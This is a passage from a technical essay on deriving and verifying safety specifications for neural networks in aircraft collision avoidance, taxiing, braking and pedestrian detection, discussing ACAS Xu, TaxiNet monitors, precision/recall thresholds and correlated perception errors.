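In a third encounter, the ownship was fast, at 964 feet per second, and the collision seems to have been avoidable if the system had stopped advising a right turn in the last few seconds. In a fourth, the intruder was comparatively slow, at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship and the numerical value of the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

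These encounters show that the listed properties do not entail R. D was true by construction, and eight of the ten properties held for at least some of the networks, yet R was false. Making the networks satisfy the remaining properties would not have helped in the encounters at equal altitude. Properties 7 and 8 concern only the networks for a large vertical separation, which are not used in those encounters, and property 2 applies only when the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The properties fall short because each describes a single output in a small region of inputs, whereas a collision results from a sequence of outputs over a minute or more, each reasonable on its own.

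Simulation would not reliably have found these problems either. Developers originally evaluated ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. When Bak and Tran ran batches of that size with random starting conditions, each batch contained about 17 near collisions if the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. If their altitudes were converging, only about one batch in 14 contained any. Nearly all of these cases combined a very slow ownship with a very fast intruder. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, the fastest ownship in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

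They then strengthened D by assuming that the ownship always flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Under this assumption, the system with rounding is safe, and the proof took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the assumption rules out most flights anyone would want to protect. The proof also covers only the system with rounding, not the original networks.

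### What became of the benchmark

The networks that both groups studied came from an early prototype, but the ten properties are still in use. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark for neural network verification, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes it, as 186 separate checks. These checks now measure solver speed. Some of them took days in 2017, but even a solver that resolved all of them in seconds would provide no evidence that the aircraft stay apart.

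Some aviation researchers have since chosen a much stronger S, which requires the output to equal the table's output everywhere. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues studied a design that achieves this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), using two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for horizontal manoeuvres and one for vertical. They run a trained network on every point of the table's grid and store the points where it is wrong in a small extra table, the safety net. In operation, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

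This removes the need to prove anything about the network, since even a poor network becomes correct with a large enough safety net. The guarantee applies to the points of the grid and not to the continuous values between them. The safety argument must also still show that following the table keeps aircraft apart.

### Starting from the requirement

One can begin with R and work out what any function in the network's place would have to satisfy, instead of guessing a list of properties. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway et al., 2026) derives S for the antibiotic device this way, and the resulting S limits the sum of the present concentration and the new dose's peak. The paper first derives from R a condition on the concentration at every later moment, which a network solver cannot handle. It then considers only the moment when the new dose peaks, which turns the condition into a linear one on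 a single input and output.

The derived S is sufficient but stricter than R requires. By the time the new dose peaks, the body will have eliminated some of the earlier drug, so a slightly larger dose would also be safe. A network that violates S might therefore never cause an overdose. By contrast, a network could satisfy the ACAS Xu properties and still cause a collision.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a general method for systems that someone has already analysed without a neural network. It starts from a control envelope, a rule for which actions are permitted in each state that doesn't choose among them. The running example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. R requires that the gap between them never closes. The envelope always permits full braking, but permits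 other accelerations only when the gap and the closing speed meet certain conditions.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what such conditions must achieve. Suppose the rear car is closing at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and chooses a new acceleration once a second. If it brakes immediately, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before the cars' speeds match. If it coasts for a second first, the gap shrinks by 20 metres, and if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for that second, by 25.4 metres. With a gap of 22 metres, a safe envelope can therefore permit coasting but not that acceleration. A network can choose between coasting and braking, perhaps to save fuel or make the ride more comfortable.

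The method has four steps:

1. Someone proves that the envelope is safe, in a logic for systems that mix software decisions with differential equations. For the cars, the theorem has the form: initial conditions → [(controller; physics)*] gap > 0. The star means that the controller and the physics may alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the gap is positive after every possible run.
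2. The proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that every round preserves, like the bound on q in the cross-wind example.
3. An existing technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that states, for each gap and closing speed, which new accelerations are permitted.
4. S is the statement that whenever the inputs satisfy the invariant, the network's output satisfies this formula. A solver then searches for an input that breaks S.

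Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such input exists, the safety theorem still holds when the network replaces the envelope. This is because the network then does only what the envelope permits, and the theorem already covers every permitted choice. In terms of D, S ⊢ R, the envelope's proof establishes the entailment, and D consists of the initial conditions and the equations of motion.

Step 4 is difficult in practice because braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so S contains curves, while fast solvers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Mosaic that encloses each curve between straight-line pieces, gives the resulting linear problems to an existing solver, and checks every apparent counterexample against the original curve. Mosaic also avoids redundant problems. In their aircraft example, a simple expansion of S could produce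 up to 39 trillion separate queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

### Unsafe regions in the vertical system

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks, each with 270 ReLUs, for the vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They took the envelope from Jeannin and colleagues, who had proved it safe and had shown that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. A network that copied that proposal perfectly would therefore not have been enough to ensure R.

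The solver checked the networks separately for each of eight previous advisories. The networks meet S after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and the solver needed less than half an hour for each. They violate S after the other six, which are all orders to climb or descend at some minimum rate. For these six, the solver listed every region of inputs in which the output violates S. It found almost 114,000 regions in total, ranging from 5,259 for one previous advisory to 49,428 for another. In one encounter from these regions, the pilot has just received an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's next advisory is to descend at that rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

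A complete list of unsafe regions is more useful than a few examples, because developers can retrain the network on those regions or switch to another controller there. But the two positive results apply only to intruders in level flight. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples after "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well. Teuber and colleagues also followed earlier work in leaving "clear of conflict" out of the check, so a network could pass and still give no warning when the pilot needs one.

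Where the networks do meet S, the guarantee has no time limit. Tools that compute every reachable state step by step cannot offer this. Each set of states they compute is slightly too large, and Sirman and colleagues point out that the excess accumulates until the tool can no longer rule out an unsafe state, even if the system would never enter one. Teuber and colleagues note that the resulting guarantees typically cover seconds, not minutes or hours. That may be enough for a short manoeuvre, but a cruise control must be safe for a trip of any length. These tools also fail on some problems that do have a time limit. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) surveyed them and found that none could verify a standard benchmark about docking a spacecraft.

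An invariant avoids this accumulation. Bak and Tran's backward search also has no fixed time limit, since it continues until no earlier states remain, but it relies on the rounding to keep the number of cases finite. VerSAILLE requires that someone has already found an envelope and an invariant, and that the network receives the quantities used to express them. A network that receives camera images does not meet the second requirement.

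### Computing the weakest assumption

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) deal with cameras by leaving the network out of the analysis. They compute what the rest of the system needs from the network to be safe.

Their method rests on assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract is a promise that a component delivers a guarantee whenever its stated assumptions hold. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The rule for combining two components is:

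from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system made of both components, and "true" means that no assumption is needed. In this application, M₁ is the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, M₂ is the perception network and its camera, P is the requirement R, and the assumption A corresponds to S. The first premise is the entailment, with M₁ as part of D, and the second premise is the claim that the component meets its specification.

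Many different assumptions would make the first premise true. The most useful is the weakest, meaning the least demanding condition on M₂ that still makes the system safe. If M₂ satisfies it, the system has property P, and if M₂ violates it, the system does not. An algorithm can compute it when M₁ is a finite transition system, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action:

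1. Combine M₁ with an error state, so that every run that violates P ends there.
2. Hide all actions except those at the interface between M₁ and M₂, such as the estimates that the network sends to the controller.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible actions can lead to. If any one of the merged states is the error state, treat the whole group as an error. A sequence therefore counts as bad if it could lead to a violation, even if it does not always do so.
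4. Some sequences of visible actions never occur in M₁. Send these to an extra state where anything may happen, since there is no reason to forbid them.
5. Delete the error state and every arrow into it. The sequences that remain possible are exactly those that the weakest assumption allows.

The algorithm needs no data from the network and no knowledge of how the network works. It allows for the network's estimates to be wrong in any way at any time, and removes only the sequences of estimates that could cause harm.

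### An aircraft that taxis by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental 24-layer network that takes images of a taxiway from a camera on an aircraft. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and that line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The safety requirement R is that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line and never points more than 35 degrees away from it.

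In the coarsest version of the model, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the position into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres on either side of the line, and the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. This makes nine possible estimates. The controller responds to each estimate with one of three commands (turn left, go straight or turn right), and three estimates lead to each command. The modelled aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. If every estimate is correct, it never violates R.

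The weakest assumption shows how far the estimates can depart from the truth. If it includes both true and estimated states, one can read off which estimates are acceptable in each situation that the modelled aircraft can reach:

| True position and heading | Commands that avoid an immediate error | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre, pointing straight | any | 9 |
| In the centre, pointing left or right | any except a further turn the same way | 6 |
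| On the left or right, pointing straight | any except a turn towards the nearer edge | 6 |
| On the left pointing left, or on the right pointing right | only a turn back | 3 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues call each of these conditions a local specification, because it concerns a single image rather than a sequence. One covers an aircraft on the right of the taxiway and pointing right. It allows the correct estimate, "right, pointing right", and two wrong ones, "centre, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". All three make the controller turn left. If the network meets every local specification, it satisfies the weakest assumption. Local specifications are convenient for testing and training because developers can apply them to individual labelled images.

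A large estimation error can be acceptable while a small one is not. Suppose the aircraft is 7 metres to the right of the line and pointing 12 degrees to the right. An estimate of 2 metres to the left and 12 degrees to the right is wrong by 9 metres, but it is acceptable because it counts as "centre, pointing right". If the aircraft is instead 3 metres to the right, pointing 12 degrees to the right, and the network estimates 2.5 metres and 11 degrees, the estimate counts as "centre, pointing straight". The controller then steers straight ahead and the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway. The coarse grid exaggerates the contrast, since a real aircraft in that position would have some distance left before the edge. Still, average accuracy, the usual measure of a perception network, can be a poor substitute for an S derived from R.

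The computed assumptions are much smaller than the models of the controller and dynamics. For the three-by-three grid, the assumption that refers only to estimates has 7 states, while the model has 99. On the finest grid that Păsăreanu and colleagues tried, with 101 positions and 3 headings, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Computing that assumption took less than a minute and a half.

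### The premise that remains unproved

This establishes only the first premise, that the system is safe if the component satisfies the assumption S. The second premise, that the network and camera together satisfy S, remains unproven. A proof would have to cover every image the camera might take on a taxiway, including those with skid marks, bad light or rain. Păsăreanu and colleagues call formal checking of this premise infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely.

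The fallback is a run-time monitor, a program that checks the network's estimates during operation and aborts as soon as a sequence of them violates the assumption. The aircraft does not know its true position, which is why it has a perception network, so the monitor has to use the version of the assumption that refers only to estimates. This version is more restrictive than the one that refers to the true position, and for some systems it could allow no behaviour at all.

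The monitor can detect a dangerous error from estimates alone because, in the model, the aircraft starts at a fixed point, each estimate leads to one command, and each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way. The monitor can therefore work out the true position by dead reckoning. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor's guarantee depends heavily on D. If a gust of wind or a slippery surface moves the real aircraft differently from the model, the monitor will track the wrong position. Safety also depends on what happens after an abort. Stopping may be safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent option.

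To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images, recorded how often it gave each estimate in each true state, and put these frequencies into a probabilistic model of the whole system. The published frequencies also illustrate the difference between accuracy and safety. Both parts of the estimate are correct only about 31% of the time, whether the aircraft is on the left and pointing left or on the right and pointing right. But the estimate is acceptable about 97% of the time in the first situation and only about 74% in the second, so the monitor would abort about nine times as often in the second.

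The model with the monitor never violated R, however many steps it took. But for both versions of the network examined, the probability of violating the assumption, and so of aborting, tended to 1 as the number of steps increased, though it rose much more slowly for the more accurate network. Some increase of this kind is unavoidable when every step carries a risk. With an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step, for example, the monitor would stop the aircraft within 100 steps about 63% of the time.

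## Specifying tasks that can only be defined by examples

TaxiNet's local specifications depend on the aircraft's true distance from the centre line, which a surveyor could measure, but a network that detects pedestrians has no such quantity to refer to. Like the accuracy demand on the lane-keeping network, "detect every pedestrian" is not yet a specification, because the word "pedestrian" belongs to the vocabulary of R and D and nobody can replace it with a formula over pixel values. Chechik (2019), in *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, explains that without a specification there can be no deductive proof, so engineers test samples instead, and the results cannot formally justify conclusions about untested cases.

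Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the properties that researchers had tried to verify. They consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception, and suggest specifying the whole system instead. For an automatic emergency brake they write

G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, obstacle) > Δ]

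where G means "at all times" and Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula is precise, but it is R and not S, since it does not mention the network's output. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from formulas like this one. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

Many of the properties in their catalogue need no definition of a pedestrian, because they compare the network's outputs with each other. Robustness requires that a small change to the pixels leave the output unchanged. Semantic invariance requires the same when, for example, an object moves or grows within the image. But a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies both, and a car that relies on it will not brake for pedestrians. These properties therefore cannot entail R on their own.

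Seshia and colleagues also propose a "semantic" robustness that compares scenes rather than pixels. A scene is a list of road users, their positions and the state of the road, and a rendering procedure turns it into an image. With this procedure, one could write the missing S directly as "for every scene that contains a pedestrian, the network reports one in the rendered image". The difficult part is then D, which has to include the assumption that rendered images resemble what a real camera records.

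### Data in place of a specification

In practice the training data takes the place of S. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls the trained model "a learned specification derived from data", and notes that a system can therefore behave incorrectly even though its code is correct. A set of labelled images is at least in the right terms, since each entry pairs pixels with an answer, but it specifies answers only for the images it contains. A network could memorise 100,000 labelled images, answer at random on all others, and still match every label. The safety argument therefore needs an assumption about how the labelled images relate to those the car will encounter.

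*The importance of intent*, a short University of York essay by Rob Ashmore, suggests a way to examine that relation. His example is the rule behind the Warsaw accident, that thrust reversers should work only on the ground. A designer who asks what the rule is for can list the cases it has to cover, such as a broken switch, a crosswind landing or a wet runway. Developers of a learned component cannot write these cases into code, but they can ask how the training data represents each one and how the tests address it. Ashmore concedes that data on some failures may be difficult or unethical to obtain. The list is also limited to cases somebody has thought of.

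### Berry's stop signs

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Berry accepts that nobody will completely specify a task that can only be defined by examples. He treats what people do in practice as correct, and makes S, the specification in the Zave–Jackson formula, a set of measures with thresholds and the contextual information needed to judge the values. His main measures are recall, the share of the correct answers that the network returns, and precision, the share of the returned answers that are correct.

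In one example, a network searches 1,000 images for stop signs. Of these images, 200 contain a sign. The network returns 400, of which 190 contain one.

| | Returned | Not returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No stop sign | 210 | 590 | 800 |

Recall is 190/200, or 95%, and precision is 190/400, or 47.5%.

Suppose developers use the network to collect training images for another network. People check the 400 images it returns and discard the 210 wrong ones. This is tedious, but without the network they would have to check all 1,000. Berry would accept the network if checking takes less time than doing the whole task by hand and results in better recall. If the same network were used in a car, nobody could check its answers before the car had to brake, and more than half of the signs it reported would not be there. The car would keep stopping for no visible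 reason, and the drivers behind could run into it.

The network and its scores are the same in both cases, but R and D differ. When the network is used to collect images, R is a good collection, and D includes a person who checks every returned image. When it is used to stop a car, R is safe stopping, and D includes a surprised driver behind the car. A threshold on precision is essential to the argument for the car but unnecessary for image collection.

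Berry himself assigns the letters a little differently. He keeps a single R for both uses, "Return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would", and puts the differing thresholds into S. That makes the entailment easy, because thresholds copied from human performance more or less guarantee performance like a human's. But this R is about which images are returned, not what happens on the road. The safety claim depends on a later step, where he concludes without a separate argument that a network with human recall and precision will cause no more accidents than a human driver.

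He also includes in D the assumption that the training data is true and representative of the world. Whether the network meets S then becomes an empirical question, which people answer by measuring a sample rather than by proof. The answer requires judgment and isn't a plain yes or no. For instance, someone has to decide what to do if one measure just misses its threshold while the others pass.

Even the scores can depend on whether the examples are representative. In the example, one image in five had a stop sign. Suppose that on the road it is one in a hundred, and that the network makes errors at the same rates. Out of 10,000 images, it will then return 95 of the 100 with a sign and about 2,600 of the 9,900 without, so its precision falls from 47.5% to about 3.5%. Whether the network meets a precision threshold therefore depends partly on how common stop signs are. Berry lists specificity,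 the share of sign-free images that the network correctly leaves out, among the alternatives to study. Specificity is 590/800, or about 74%, in both settings. If S is written in terms of recall and specificity, the frequency of signs stays in D, where someone can check it.

He proposes using the average recall and precision of the experts who label the test images as the thresholds for the car. He guesses that both are about 99% but says somebody needs to test this. If one image in a hundred has a sign, 99% recall and precision allow one false alarm per 9,900 sign-free images.

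### Refining "detect a pedestrian"

Recall treats a missed pedestrian 100 metres away like one directly in front of the car. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, replaces the single score with an assume-guarantee contract:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A describes the operating domain and the rest of the system, and G limits the output of the learned system M. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial to serve as G. Burton wants G to state what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the network must still detect one, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

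An example with invented numbers shows where the last figure comes from. A car travels at 15 metres per second, and its camera takes ten images a second, so the car moves 1.5 metres between images. Its brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the first detection and slow it at 7.5 metres per second squared. It therefore travels 3 metres before braking and 15 metres while braking, or 18 metres in total. If a person standing in the road comes into view 30 metres ahead, the network can miss them in seven images in a row and detect them in the eighth, at 19.5 metres, and the car will still stop 1.5 metres short of the person.

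On a wet road, where the brakes can decelerate the car at only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 25.5 metres to stop. The network can miss the person in only two images and must detect them in the third. R is the same, but the change in D means that a sufficient S must be much stricter. If the person steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, no S is sufficient on either road, so the car has to drive more slowly past parked vans.

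An engineer can derive S from R in this way, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, and the result is easier to meet than a requirement for detection in every image. Burton adds other guarantees, such as limits on position error and a requirement that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 be correct. He accepts that nobody can prove the contract for every input, so he instead requires a minimum probability that G holds when A does. Estimating this probability, especially when misses in successive images are related, is a separate problem.

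The refined contract still contains the word "pedestrian", and adding more detail does not remove it. Berry makes this complaint about an earlier proposal by Rahimi and colleagues, who specified that the detector shall detect pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair. He could not see how this was more usable than the vaguer requirements it was meant to replace. Developers can still use it to decide which images to collect, and Burton's causal model shows why that matters.

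In this model, a cause such as unsuitable training data leaves an insufficiency in the network. The insufficiency does no harm until a certain input, called the triggering condition, makes the network produce a wrong output. If later processing does not catch the error, the system may act unsafely. Burton lists under-specification among the causes of missed pedestrians. For example, if nobody states that people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians, the training set may contain none, and a wheelchair user on a crossing then becomes a triggering condition. His countermeasures are to balance the training set, which developers check against a model of the operating domain, and to compare the network's output with other sensors while the car is driving.

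Testing against S would not reveal such a gap, because the tests would have the same gap. Burton says an argument that the requirements have no significant gaps is essential to the safety case, but he leaves that argument outside the scope of his paper.

### Training a second network to supply the missing word

If nobody can define a term with a formula, a classifier might learn it from examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, using a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

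People first label images by whether the road bends right. The researchers then train a small classifier to reproduce these labels from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers instead of from the pixels. A solver searches for values in that layer that make the classifier output "bends right" and the rest of the Audi network output "far left". The search stays manageable even for a very large network because it covers only the last few layers. It also covers only values within the ranges produced by the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, so the car has to check during operation that the values stay within those ranges.

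Cheng and colleagues proved the property under these conditions. They could not prove a more useful property, that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect that the problem lies in the network itself. For some other terms, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier was barely better than chance. Their explanation is that layers close to the output have already discarded information the network does not need for its answer.

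The S in this proof is fully formal because it refers to the classifier's output and not to the road. D therefore has to include the assumption that the classifier is right about every image the car might meet. Cheng and colleagues state this openly as an assumption of perfect generalisation. If the classifier misses some right bends, the proof does not cover those images, and the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend the classifier misses. Someone has to estimate γ from labelled examples, so the method still depends on examples. It replaces a question about the safety of the large network with a question about the accuracy of a small one, which is progress if "bends right" is easier to learn than steering.

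### Requirements drawn from human perception

Another way to avoid a definition is to ask when people stop recognising the object. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that a change to an image should not affect the network's decision if it does not affect a person's. They use a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. They measure the size of a change from 0 (unnoticeable to people) to 1, using an existing formula for how much of an image's visual information survives.

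About 2,000 people then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether there was a car. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image. A statistical test located the size of change at which human performance drops. For frost, people's accuracy held up to 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. Each figure goes into a requirement:

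- Correctness-preservation: for frost up to 0.84, the network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- Prediction-preservation: for frost up to 0.91, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the frost is barely noticeable.

The requirement on predictions refers only to images and outputs, not labels, so it passes Jackson and Zave's vocabulary test, which "detect every car" fails. The requirement on correctness still relies on terms that describe the world, because it uses labels.

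Both requirements compare a network's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals, so an inaccurate network can satisfy either one. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network satisfies correctness-preservation although it is right about only one in three original images and one in three altered images. A network that answers "no car" to every image satisfies prediction-preservation because its answer never changes. An argument for R therefore also needs a minimum accuracy on clear images. Hu and colleagues present their requirements as covering only one aspect of correctness.

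None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the shortfalls were often small. ResNet50, a well-known network, was right about 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy ones. The test adds a margin for random variation, about one percentage point in this case, to the drop in accuracy and requires the total to be zero or less. With a margin that large, even a network that made no errors on the noisy images would have failed, so the result reflects the design of the test as well as the quality of the networks.

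The human thresholds add assumptions to D. Each applies to one task, one kind of change and one kind of image. For the tiny pictures of another data set, the frost limit on accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Using the thresholds also assumes that artificial frost resembles real frost on a lens, and that people who see a picture for a fifth of a second can stand in for drivers. Drivers can look for longer and watch the scene move, so the thresholds may set a lower standard than an attentive driver could meet.

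### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Thresholds based on average human performance limit how many mistakes a network makes but not which ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how far people and networks make mistakes on the same images. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ will agree by chance, in the sense of being both right or both wrong, on a fraction

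c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the images. If they actually agree on a fraction o, their error consistency is

κ = (o − c) / (1 − c)

which is 0 for independent observers and 1 for observers who always fail together. The experiments used unusual pictures, such as line drawings and objects with the surface texture of something else. People agreed with each other well beyond chance, and networks agreed with each other even more. But for two of the three kinds of picture, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero.

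Suppose that a person and a network each detect 99% of 10,000 pedestrians, so each misses 100. If their errors are independent, they both miss only about one of the same pedestrians, so the network misses about 99 people whom the human driver would have seen. The network has the same recall as the person and meets Berry's threshold, but whether the number of accidents is also the same depends on who those 99 people are. A pedestrian in plain view in daylight tends to assume that drivers have noticed them, and may step out. That assumption belongs to D and is usually true with a human driver, but replacing the driver with a network of equal recall can make it false.

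Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies between vision models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. Even at 0.45, the network in the example would miss about 54 people whom the driver would have seen. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted images by how difficult people find them before comparing models with people. Models were usually more accurate than people on the clearest images. On mildly distorted ones, several models made errors similar to people's, and models trained on both images and text were most consistently the closest to people. Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with each other.

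In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) recalculate earlier results with confidence intervals and find that the difference between people and machines is probably real, but that many reported differences between models could be noise. They also prove that κ, the measure of error consistency, is zero whenever exactly one of the two observers is perfect. A flawless pedestrian detector would therefore score zero for consistency with people, who make mistakes, so a low score does not by itself show that a network is dangerous.

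Different mistakes can even be useful. Berry describes a medical start-up with several networks, each of which finds at most half of the correct answers. They find mostly different ones, so the company plans to run them all and combine the results. Having both a driver and a network watch the road could help in the same way. The objection applies when the network replaces the driver and the argument relies on their scores being equal.

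The requirements of Hu and colleagues partly address this, since they test the network under conditions in which people still succeed. But they too compare averages, so a network can pass while failing on particular images that everyone finds easy. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers an aircraft's emergency braking system and derives the minimum performance of the object detector from the numerical safety objectives for the whole system, rather than from human performance. The threshold then comes from R, as in the braking example, and it doesn't matter whether the network fails like a person. Engineers would still have to show that its failures are not concentrated in the situations where a missed object does the most harm.

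## From measured error rates to a claim about the system

Burton's contract for a pedestrian detector has to hold only with a minimum probability. With such a premise, an argument can no longer conclude that the car is safe, only that it is safe with some probability. If D and S together entail R, then R can fail only when D or S fails, so

P(R fails) ≤ P(D fails) + P(S fails)

This inequality holds no matter how the failures are related, but all three probabilities must refer to the same unit, such as an hour of driving. Tests usually measure the error rate per image. Suppose a network violates S on one image in a million and the camera takes ten images a second. An hour of driving produces 36,000 images, so the chance that the network violates S at least once in that hour could be as high as 3.6%.

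The probabilities must also refer to the same distribution. A rate of "one in a million" applies to images drawn in a particular way, and a different mix of weather, streets and speeds would give a different rate. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses the distribution of images that arises while a vehicle drives in its operational design domain with one particular network. The definition includes the network because, in a closed loop, its outputs affect what the camera sees next. An error rate measured on images from a human-driven car therefore, strictly speaking, applies to a different distribution.

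### Ten missed frames in a row

The 3.6% figure is too pessimistic for a car that can tolerate an isolated error. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, but the car's braking fails only if the detector misses the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given run is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³.

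Suppose that the detector misses one in every 1,000 pedestrians in all frames, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and misses each of the others in about 4.9% of frames. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is at least 10⁻³, ten billion times higher than if the misses were independent. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours, the braking fails about once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10¹⁵.

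A test on separate images, each showing a different pedestrian, would measure 5% in both cases. Testers have to follow individual pedestrians through consecutive frames to tell the cases apart. Among 5,000 pedestrians, they would expect about five whom the detector misses in every frame in one case, and none in the other.

The 5% rate alone entails very little. A run of ten misses includes a miss in the first frame, so its probability cannot exceed 5%, but it could be anything from zero up to that. The argument needs an extra premise about how misses occur together, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

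| Extra premise, given an average miss rate of 5% | Chance that ten given frames are all misses |
|---|---|
| None | between 0 and 0.05 |
| All misses are independent | 10⁻¹³ |
| Misses of any one pedestrian are independent, and the detector misses no pedestrian in more than 20% of frames | at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The miss rate is 32% in heavy rain, which covers a tenth of all encounters, and 2% otherwise, with independent misses in each kind of weather | 10⁻⁶ |
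| After a miss, the chance of another miss is 50% | 10⁻⁴ |
| The detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame | at least 10⁻³ |
| After a miss, the chance of another miss is 90% | 0.02 |

The rows about a miss that follows a miss use two probabilities that Salako and Zhao (2022) treat as separate unknowns in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*: X, that the software fails on a given execution, and Λ, that it fails again immediately after a failure. If each result depends only on the previous frame's, the chance of ten misses in a row is XΛ⁹.

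Independence is the least plausible premise in the table, because camera images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same light against nearly the same background. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated, although standard tracking models assume otherwise. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

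Runs of this length matter in realistic designs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the miss rate were 5% and misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small to check with any realistic amount of driving.

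Salay and colleagues designed a form of argument that requires such a premise to be explicit. They point out that an earlier template by Bloomfield and colleagues gives sample claims about a vehicle's crash rate and about the share of traffic lights a network identifies, but no argument connecting the two. Their method starts by listing hazardous misperception patterns. Each consists of a driving scenario, such as waiting to turn left, and the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. The probability of a crash depends on how often the scenario occurs, how often such a sequence occurs within it, and how often a crash follows.

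Salay and colleagues further divide the rate of each sequence according to conditions that affect perception. This helps because one cause of related misses, such as rain, would otherwise be hidden in an average. They then derive the resulting rates from the error rates for single frames, which requires a premise like those in the table. Every step in the argument is deductive except at the bottom, where they allow generalisation from test results.

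### Perception contracts

Instead of counting errors, engineers can ask which errors the rest of the system tolerates. A perception contract is a bound on the outputs a perception network may give in each true state, chosen so that the closed loop stays safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a definition that, with some letters changed, uses these symbols:

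- x is the true state, such as the car's position and speed, and e stands for conditions such as fog and light.
- h(x, e) is the output of the camera and network in that state and those conditions.
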